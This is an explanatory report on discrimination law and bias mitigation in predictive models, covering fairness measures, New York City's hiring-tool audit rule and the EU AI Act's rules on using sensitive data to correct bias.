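# Discrimination law and bias mitigation in models that predict categories or amounts

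## Where bias can be corrected and what discrimination law forbids

A predictive model is a statistical rule, usually learned from past records, that uses what an organisation knows about a person to estimate something it does not know, such as whether an applicant will do well in a job, how likely a borrower is to default, or what a patient's care will cost next year. Employers, lenders, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use these estimates to make decisions about people. The records often reflect earlier discrimination or contain little data on some groups, and a model that fits them well reproduces those faults. Computer scientists call the result bias, and since about 2009 they have published many methods for reducing it.

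Discrimination law, which is older than bias mitigation methods, forbids treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. It also restricts practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group. The law and the methods have much the same aim, but they can conflict because most methods need to use the protected characteristic. How serious the conflict is depends on the stage at which bias is corrected and on whether the model predicts a category or an amount.

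### Three places to intervene

*Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) uses a hiring example. A company trains a model on the applications of people it has hired, then uses it to choose whom to interview. Amazon once built a recruitment tool that turned out to be biased against women because the company had hired few of them. Suppose the model in the example has the same bias.

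Pre-processing changes the training data before a model is trained. The company could find women in the old records who were narrowly rejected, relabel them as hired, relabel a few borderline men as rejected, and train on the altered file. The main advantage is that any learning algorithm can use this file. The drawback is that this method alters the historical record. Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues (2020) add in *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* that developers have little control over how far such edits change the finished model.

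In-processing reduces bias during training, when a model's internal numbers are adjusted to make a measure of its errors as small as possible. The company can add a penalty to that measure that grows with the gap between the shares of men and women invited, which reduces the gap at the expense of some accuracy. Training many candidate models and searching for one with a smaller gap is also in-processing. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because training optimizes for both at once. It requires access to the training process, which a company that bought its model from a vendor may not have.

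Post-processing changes the model's outputs without changing the data or the model. For example, the company could invite men who score 60 or more and women who score 55 or more. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives separate thresholds for different groups as a standard example. This stage takes the least work because nobody has to retrain the model.

### A category, a score or an amount

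In the hiring example, the model predicts a category, either interview or no interview. Many regulated models instead predict a number. Some produce a score, which a person or a rule later turns into a decision by applying a cut-off. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) cite estimates of job success, first-year college grades and default risk as examples. They report that practitioners often resist tools that recommend only yes or no, because such tools limit their autonomy. Other models produce an amount that the person pays or receives, such as an insurance premium or a salary, and no one later turns that amount into a decision. Even a small change in a premium therefore matters to every customer, while a small change in a score matters only to people near the cut-off.

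Research has concentrated on models that predict categories. Waller and colleagues found that most proposed methods assume a binary outcome. They limit their own legal analysis to binary decisions, though they expect many of their legal recommendations to carry over to other kinds of decisions. The evidence is also narrow. An earlier survey, *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023), collected 33 methods from 25 papers, and researchers had tested 32 of them on the same extract from the 1994 US census. The usual task with that extract is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, which turns an amount into a yes-or-no category.

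### Equal rates and equal distributions

To say how biased a model is, one needs a measure. Demographic parity, the commonest, asks for equal selection rates. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for "selected" and $A$ for a person's group; then for any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b).$$

This ignores whether the people selected were suitable. Equalised odds takes suitability into account. The true positive rate is the share of suitable candidates whom the model selects, the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable candidates whom it selects, and equalised odds requires both to match across groups. With $Y$ for actual suitability, the condition is

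$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

An example with six people shows how these measures work. The three people in group A score 50, 60 and 70, and the three in group B score 40, 50 and 60. The impact ratio in the last column is group B's selection rate divided by group A's. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign.

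| Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 |

With the same scores, the ratio of selection rates ranges from perfect equality to total exclusion, depending on the cut-off. The gap between the group averages (60 for A, 50 for B) is 10 regardless of the cut-off. If the numbers were salaries in thousands, there would be no cut-off or selection rate, and the gap of 10 would be the most obvious thing to measure.

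The two measures can also conflict. Suppose the three people who score 60 or more would do well in the job and the other three would not. A cut-off of 60 then makes no mistakes, so equalised odds holds, but demographic parity fails because the model selects two of three people in group A and one of three in group B. If the cut-off is lowered to 50 for group B alone, the model selects two of three in each group and parity holds. Equalised odds now fails, because the model selects one of B's two unsuitable candidates but rejects A's only unsuitable candidate.

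What should demographic parity mean for a number on a scale? A yes-or-no prediction has only one quantity to compare, the share of yeses, and two groups with the same share have the same distribution. A continuous prediction has a different share for every possible cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues therefore require equality at all of them. For a model $f$ whose predictions run from 0 to 1,

$$P(f(X) \ge z \mid A=a) = P(f(X) \ge z) \quad \text{for every group } a \text{ and every } z \text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

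That is the same as requiring identical distributions of predictions in every group, which is how *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) defines the term. If the distributions are identical, any single cut-off that a later user applies to everyone will select the same share of each group. Equal averages don't guarantee this. If all three members of group B scored 60, both groups would average 60, but a cut-off of 70 would select one person from A and nobody from B.

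Requiring full equality of distributions can considerably reduce accuracy. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) argue that this requirement is often too strict because it forces changes in parts of the scale that nobody is worried about. They propose parity only at selected points. Their regulatory examples are pay reporting rules in the EU and the UK, which concentrate on medians and quartiles, and lending audits, which look at approval rates at the cut-offs lenders use.

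Equalised odds is harder to apply to predicted amounts, because an amount has no true or false positives. One substitute, in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019), requires that the model's errors, the differences between predicted and actual amounts, do not depend on the protected characteristic. In the paper's example of car insurance, where young drivers make more claims, demographic parity requires the same average price at every age, whereas this rule lets young drivers pay more as long as the model's errors do not vary with age. Agarwal and colleagues instead propose a limit on the average error in each group. Choosing among these is a policy decision about who should bear a real difference in cost.

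### Direct and indirect discrimination

The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct and indirect discrimination in Article 2, which Better Regulation's *Article 2 Concept of discrimination* (2000) reproduces. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. The UK's Equality Act 2010 has the same structure. An interview model that deducts points for being a woman discriminates directly. A model that rewards years of experience looks neutral but tends to disadvantage the young, so the employer needs to justify it. Neither definition depends on selection rates,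 so a disadvantage can be a higher bill as well as a lost interview.

American law has close counterparts, disparate treatment and disparate impact, in separate statutes for employment, credit and housing. The employment statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) sets out how a disparate impact claim proceeds. The claimant first shows that a practice has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt what lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative, meaning an available alternative that meets the employer's legitimate needs with less disparate impact.

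EU and UK claims follow a similar path with fewer formal stages. According to Waller and colleagues, the claimant must show a harm that affects a protected group significantly, and disproportionately compared with others in a similar situation. The burden of proof then moves to the defendant, which must either disprove the causal link or show that it pursued a legitimate interest in a necessary and proportionate way. Alternatives matter to that test, since a practice is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. Statistics also carry less weight, because European courts have tended to prefer to look at the circumstances of the individual case.

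US and European law differ more sharply on intent. Disparate treatment in the US depends on a discriminatory motive. In a guide for machine learning researchers, the Stanford AI Lab explains that claimants seldom have direct proof of motive but can ask a court to infer it from differences in how an employer treated similar people. The wording of the European definition doesn't require a motive. The test is the grounds for the treatment, so an employer who disfavours men out of a sincere wish to help women still treats men less favourably on grounds of sex. Software has no motives, and Waller and colleagues conclude that an inquiry into intent has to examine the people who built or deployed it.

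Indirect discrimination has traditionally required no intent in any of the three jurisdictions, but the US government now disputes this. In June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they expose employers to liability regardless of likely intent. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The claimant must prove that the specific practice directly caused the disparity and identify an alternative that is equally effective for the employer. This makes the employer's step much easier and the claimant's steps harder. According to an excerpt in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*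 (2026), the underlying idea is to keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting hidden intentional discrimination.

An opinion of this kind does not repeal a statute. In August 2026 the National Law Review noted that Congress had not amended Title VII, that no court had yet addressed the new reading, and that employees could still bring disparate impact claims themselves. However, it expected the EEOC to end or sharply reduce such investigations. An American employer with a biased hiring model therefore faces less risk of government action than before, but about the same risk of a private lawsuit.

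### Positive action

All three systems leave some room for deliberately favouring a disadvantaged group. The UK's Equality Act allows positive action where it is a proportionate way to help a group overcome a disadvantage, meet its different needs or take part in an activity. Preferential treatment outside those conditions is positive discrimination, which can amount to direct discrimination against everyone else. The Race Equality Directive likewise allows member states to adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. Waller and colleagues doubt that these provisions help much with predictive models, because positive action usually means practices that promote opportunity, not methods that switch individual results by group.

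They describe the US as more permissive, with quotas and relaxed selection criteria lawful in some cases. That description is already dated. At the end of June 2026 the EEOC (2026) rescinded its 1979 guidelines on what Americans call affirmative action, which had protected employers who took race or sex into account to widen opportunities. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that the agency relied partly on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, a unanimous 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court held majority and minority claimants to the same standard of evidence. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the older Supreme Court rulings allowing some voluntary plans still stand, so employers can still cite them.

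### Using the characteristic in order to correct for it

Deleting the protected characteristic from the data, the obvious way to avoid direct discrimination, doesn't remove the bias, because permitted variables that carry information about the characteristic act as proxies for it. In American cities, neighbourhood is a proxy for race. Ntoutsi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which members of a minority and aggressive drivers both like red cars. An insurer that charges more for red cars will then charge the minority more without knowing anyone's ethnicity. Deleting the characteristic also leaves the insurer unable to measure the disparity, since it can't compare groups without knowing who is in them.

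So a developer who wants to reduce the disparity usually needs data on the protected characteristic again, which privacy law can make difficult to obtain. In an example from Waller and colleagues, ten men and ten women apply for six interviews, and the model picks four men and two women. After correction, it picks three of each. The selection rates are now equal, but one man has lost an interview and one woman has gained one because of their sex, which Waller and colleagues class as positive discrimination. When the number of places is fixed, giving a place to one person always means taking it from another. Waller and colleagues consider post-processing especially risky because it often directly changes individuals' results according to their group.

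In the six-score example, with a cut-off of 60 for A and 50 for B, a member of B with 50 points gets in and a member of A with 50 points does not. Adding 10 points to every B score and keeping one cut-off of 60 selects the same people. It also makes the two distributions identical, so it achieves demographic parity in the strict, continuous sense. Either way, two people with the same original score get different results when they differ only in their group, which closely fits the definition of direct discrimination.

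An in-processing method can avoid this comparison by using the characteristic only during training and then applying one formula to everybody, so the model does not receive the applicant's group at decision time. Methods for continuous outcomes differ in whether they need the group at that stage. The one that Charpentier and colleagues propose does, while *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) works through a salary example in which the model may not use it explicitly. This restriction is demanding for amounts. When *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) appeared, it was unclear whether any non-trivial model could satisfy parity without treating the groups differently. The paper constructed a family of such models.

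Using a single formula for everyone may not be enough to satisfy the law. Identical applications get identical results, which satisfies a comparison between individuals. But the developer chose the formula for its effect on groups, and it may equalize their rates by giving extra weight to traits that are common in one of them. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes two principles that lead to different answers. Under anti-classification, any differential treatment based on a protected characteristic is discriminatory, and even a correction made in training can look suspect. Under anti-subordination, the law should break down hierarchies between groups, and a developer may have to take the characteristic into account to do so.

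## New York City's hiring audits: one measure for selections, another for scores

Whether a model needs correcting depends first on how its bias is measured. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias measurements for commercial hiring software. The city has one formula for tools that select candidates and another for tools that score them. The second formula adapts a measure designed for yes-or-no decisions to numerical scores, and it works less well than the first.

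### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but employers don't have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

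The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains the definitions. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as by a manager. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight, even if it covers a competitor that uses the same software.

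For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, then divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. In the department's example, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) move forward, so the ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and again for combinations such as Hispanic women.

A tool that only scores people has no selection rate, because nobody has yet decided who moves forward. The rule supplies a substitute called the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If $f(X)$ is a candidate's score, $A$ the candidate's group and $m$ the median, the impact ratio for group $a$ is

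$$\frac{P(f(X) > m \mid A=a)}{\max_b P(f(X) > m \mid A=b)}.$$

The department illustrates this with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, and of the 76 women, 44.7% do, so the ratio for women is 0.82. Applying the rule amounts to checking demographic parity at a single cut-off, as if the employer accepted the top half of applicants.

### Why the first draft fell

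The department's first draft, from September 2022, compared average scores instead. A second draft, three months later, replaced the average with the median. DCWP attributes the change to issues raised in public comments but does not say which ones.

A ratio of averages can look acceptable even when a cut-off selects far more people from one group than from the other. The six people in the previous section scored 50, 60 and 70 in group A and 40, 50 and 60 in group B. The averages are 60 and 50, so the ratio is 0.83, but a cut-off of 60 selects twice as many people from A as from B. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ranking stays the same but the ratio rises to 0.94.

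The median measure doesn't have this second fault. The median of the six scores is 55, and two people in A and one in B score above it, so the ratio is 0.50. If the vendor adds the same number of points to everyone's score, the ratio stays the same.

### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio comes from federal employment law. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact, which can support a disparate impact claim.

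The four-fifths rule has never been the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio of 0.7 can still win by showing that its test is job-related. Under the Guidelines, a disparity that large may not even count if it rests on very few people, and an employer with a ratio of 0.9 can still lose if the disparity is statistically and practically significant.

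The department's example of a selection tool contains both situations. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Its ratio for them is 0.79, which fails the rule, but one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The tool also selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. That ratio is 0.84, which passes, but if the tool favoured neither group, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

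The Guidelines may soon be withdrawn. The EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind them as part of the wider federal retreat from disparate impact, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the proposal was still under review there in October 2026. Rescission would leave the city's formulas in place, because the city wrote them into its own rule and set no minimum ratio.

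Another federal proposal could cause the city more difficulty. The city's rule takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the make-up of their workforce. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*, report that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the requirement to file this form. If the form disappears, the city may have to draw up its own list of categories.

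### What a single cut-off misses

Comparing groups at the median works well if employers accept about half of their applicants. But an employer with 200 applicants and ten interview slots chooses from scores much nearer the top, where the groups may compare quite differently.

Suppose a tool scores four people in each of two groups. Group A scores 10, 30, 70 and 90, and group B scores 40, 45, 55 and 60. Both groups average 50, so the impact ratio would have been 1.00 under the first draft of the city's rule. It is also 1.00 under the final rule, because two people from each group score above 50, the median of all eight scores. The table shows what happens when an employer fills a given number of places from the top of the ranking.

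| Places | Chosen from A | Chosen from B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An employer with one or two places chooses nobody from B, despite a perfect audit result. With six places, A loses out. Real models can produce this pattern quite easily. If a model has less useful information about one group, its predictions for that group's members stay close to the average, and few of them get the highest scores.

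Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticise both of the city's measures for this reason. In one of their examples, two bell curves are centred on 50, one narrow and one wide, and both measures stay at exactly 1 however much the widths differ.

They propose calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off and then summarising the results. Let $Q(p)$ be the score that cuts off the lowest-scoring share $p$ of all candidates. The ratio for group $a$ at that cut-off is

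$$r_a(p) = \frac{P(f(X) \ge Q(p) \mid A=a)}{\max_b P(f(X) \ge Q(p) \mid A=b)}.$$

Their first summary, AucDI, is the average of this ratio over all cut-offs. Their second, PfDI, is the share of cut-offs at which the group passes the four-fifths rule:

$$\text{AucDI}_a = \int_0^1 r_a(p)\,dp, \qquad \text{PfDI}_a = \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[r_a(p) \ge 0.8]\,dp.$$

For the eight people above, AucDI is the average of a group's column in the table, and PfDI is the share of rows in which the group passes. AucDI is 0.86 for A and 0.69 for B. PfDI is 0.625 for both, because each group passes in five of the eight rows. Filippi and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.8 for either measure, so AucDI would flag B and PfDI would flag both groups. An auditor who knows roughly what share of candidates employers reject can also give more weight to the more likely cut-offs.

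They then tried the measures on real scores for 77,460 candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, and it used 50 as its cut-off. They checked each model once for sex and once for ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four of these, all for ethnicity, the impact ratios based on the median and on the company's cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group.

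| Model and group | Ratio of averages | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the actual cut-off | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.500 |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.500 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.650 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.660 |

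The ratio of averages never drops below 0.8, which supports the city's decision to abandon it. The median measure misses a real shortfall in models 3 and 5. (For model 1 the disagreement is only 0.014, so it matters little.) The proposed replacements don't perform especially well either. AucDI misses the same two shortfalls as the median. PfDI catches them, but it also flags model 2, where Asian candidates do fine at the cut-off the company actually used.

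This is to be expected, because a summary of the whole scale can't reliably show what happens at one point on it. Filippi and colleagues accept that an auditor who knows the cut-off should treat the tool as a yes-or-no system and measure there. Their alternatives are more useful for a score with no fixed cut-off, such as one a vendor sells to many employers. The four researchers work for Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits, but researchers outside the industry have reached a similar view. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic and recommend measuring disparities at all points in the distribution and disclosing the cut-offs employers set.

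### What the published audits contain

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues, who report the study in *Null Compliance* (2024), organised the search, checked the results and emailed the employers to catch anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

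These numbers are low, but they don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets the definition, and no outsider can check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. The tools may really have been that even-handed, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. There is some evidence for the second explanation. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

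Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men with women overall.

The 53% is a share of audits, not ratios, so it can be consistent with nine ratios in 386. A full audit under the city's categories has 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough for the audit to count toward the 53%. Chance will produce quite a few low ratios. If a perfectly fair tool scored 14 combined groups of 50 people each, about half of each group should score above the median, but with groups this small the highest rate would typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, for a ratio of roughly 0.6. The 53% is therefore not an estimate of how many tools are biased.

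The true figure could be higher or lower, because in 83% of the audits some applicants had not given their race or sex. In several audits, they outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would be 28%.

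The rule permits audits to use test data instead of real applicants' records when an employer has too few of them, and 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats people.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found the department's enforcement ineffective over the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to carry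 out most of the comptroller's recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Measurement without correction

Even if the audit requirement were properly enforced, no one would have to fix a biased tool. An auditor can report a ratio of 0.3, and the employer can keep using the tool if it publishes the number. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell software for complying with the law, list this among its main weaknesses in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). The hope was that publishing the results would lead job seekers to avoid biased employers and employers to demand better tools from vendors.

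An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone considering a disparate impact claim. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. They suggest that lawyers may well advise some clients not to publish. An employer can also legitimately fall outside the law by giving the score less weight in its decisions. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

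A developer who sells to these employers has more reason to improve the results, because a bad audit makes a product hard to sell. But the developer only needs to improve the published ratio, which for a scoring tool compares how often each group scores above the median. Changing scores near the middle of the ranking can improve that ratio without helping anyone who applies to an employer that interviews only the top tenth. The results also depend on the choice of data, because the rule lets an auditor pool records from several employers and leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample.

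The most direct way for a developer to reduce the gap between groups would be to add points to the disadvantaged group's scores, but federal law bans employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. It is safer to train several candidate models and choose one with a smaller gap at the cut-offs customers actually use. If those cut-offs are far from the median, the city's audit may show no improvement.

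## The European Union's rule on using sensitive data to correct bias

New York's auditors often lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. European developers have a harder problem, because data protection law may forbid them to hold some of this information. For years, EU law banned both ethnic discrimination and, in most cases, collecting the data developers needed to detect it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes an exception for correcting bias, and lawmakers widened that exception considerably in July 2026.

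### Why correction needs restricted data

Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025) gives an example based on an audit of the Dutch student grants agency. Students who live with their parents get a smaller grant, so some register a false address. The agency uses a model to flag likely cheats based on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. Any of these factors could be a proxy for ethnicity. To check this, the agency needs to know the ethnicity of at least a sample of students. It can then test whether each factor correlates with ethnicity and whether the three together predict it, since factors that look harmless separately can reveal ethnicity in combination. In the real audit, the auditors had no data on ethnicity, so they tested for disadvantage to groups that the law doesn't protect.

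Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the obstacle to using sensitive data to correct bias, because it bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists these categories: racial or ethnic background, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation.

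This list only partly matches the characteristics that discrimination law protects. The EU's directives cover six, and van Bekkum counts four of them as special categories: ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. The other two, sex and age, are ordinary personal data. A European employer can therefore compare a hiring model's results for men and women under the normal data protection rules, but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

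The GDPR allows processing sensitive data with a person's explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. Another exception covers matters of substantial public interest, but it applies only if an EU or national law provides for it. Van Bekkum knew of no national law that did so for correcting bias.

### The duty to examine data for bias

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including systems used in employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, and some safety components of products. The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer, so a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

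Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Under point (g), the provider must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it finds. *It's complicated* (2025) contrasts this duty, which concerns data, with Article 15(4), which covers biased outputs but only in systems that continue to learn after release.

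These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor who releases a hiring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid Article 10 when selling to private employers.

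### Who may use sensitive data

The original exception, Article 10(5), let only the providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data. The amending regulation deleted it and inserted Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Its first paragraph repeats the old permission for providers of high-risk systems. The second extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, and adds that nobody in this larger group has to look for bias.

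The extension in Article 4a covers, for example, the Dutch dating app Breeze. In 2023 the Dutch human rights institute concluded that Breeze could, and had to, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But van Bekkum pointed out that the developer did not yet have the exception it needed to do so, because dating apps are not high-risk.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have lowered the test for using sensitive data from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the stricter test, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps it. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected to the whole approach because the proposal made it easier to process sensitive data about people who already face discrimination, instead of placing stronger duties on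 developers and users. The final text leaves that objection largely unanswered, because it widens the permission to process sensitive data without imposing a wider duty.

### Strict necessity and the six conditions

The term "strictly necessary" comes from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice on data protection. A measure is strictly necessary if no less intrusive one would achieve the same aim and if its purpose is precisely defined. Van Bekkum concludes that a provider must decide in advance which biases it is looking for and how removing them would prevent discrimination. It should also use a sample if that is enough.

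The sample size needed depends on the smallest gap the lender wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 50% and 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 390 people from each group. For a difference between 50% and 45%, it needs about 1,570 from each. In either case, a lender with 100,000 customers would struggle to show that it needed every customer's ethnicity to run the test.

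Article 4a also sets six conditions, all of which must be met:

- **(a) Other data won't do.** The developer must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data. This is partly circular, since van Bekkum notes that generating representative synthetic data takes a sample of real data, for which the developer may need the exception.
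- **(b) Technical protection.** The developer must limit re-use by technical means and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- **(c) Controlled access.** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data, and the developer must document their access.
- **(d) No sharing.** The developer may not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access.
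- **(e) Deletion.** The developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- **(f) Written reasons.** The developer's records must explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Condition (d) causes the most practical difficulty. A vendor usually has the model while its customers have the applicants' records, and neither can pass ethnicity data to the other. The condition makes no exception for outside auditors, so it is unclear how an independent audit like the one New York requires would work. Van Bekkum thinks a provider could still receive anonymised data from a body that lawfully collected it, such as a national statistics office.

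Reusing sensitive data collected to correct bias for another purpose is clearly unlawful. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a company that collects such data to correct bias in a recruitment model and later uses them for advertising, which would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR.

The rest of the GDPR continues to apply, so a developer also needs one of the legal grounds that Article 6 requires for processing any personal data. For providers of high-risk systems, van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible ground, because Article 10 requires them to examine their data. The people whom Article 4a added have no such obligation, so a private company among them would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interest", which means telling people about the processing and letting them object. If many object, the remaining sample may no longer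 be representative.

### From testing to decision time

Article 4a permits "bias detection and correction" but doesn't name any technique, so how it applies to each stage of correction is partly open to interpretation.

Testing a model for bias fits the rule most easily, because testing is a form of detection. For providers of high-risk systems, though, the first paragraph ties the permission to Article 10(2), which concerns data sets. Van Bekkum infers that these providers may not use sensitive data to look for biases in the model itself or to monitor it after release. He wrote about the old Article 10(5), but the relevant wording is almost the same. The second paragraph is not tied to Article 10(2). It covers biases from any source that are likely to cause the listed harms, and the regulation's preamble mentions biases that result from the actions of deployers. If van Bekkum is right about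 providers, an employer may now use ethnicity data to test a hiring model in use, while the company that built the model may not.

Reweighting, a form of pre-processing that gives some training records more influence than others, fits the rule's wording best because it corrects a data set. It can require much more sensitive data than testing for bias does. Data on a few hundred people may be enough to reveal a gap between groups, but reweighting requires the developer to know the person's group for every record it reweights, because the weight depends on the group. This makes strict necessity harder to show, particularly if a smaller intervention would remove most of the gap.

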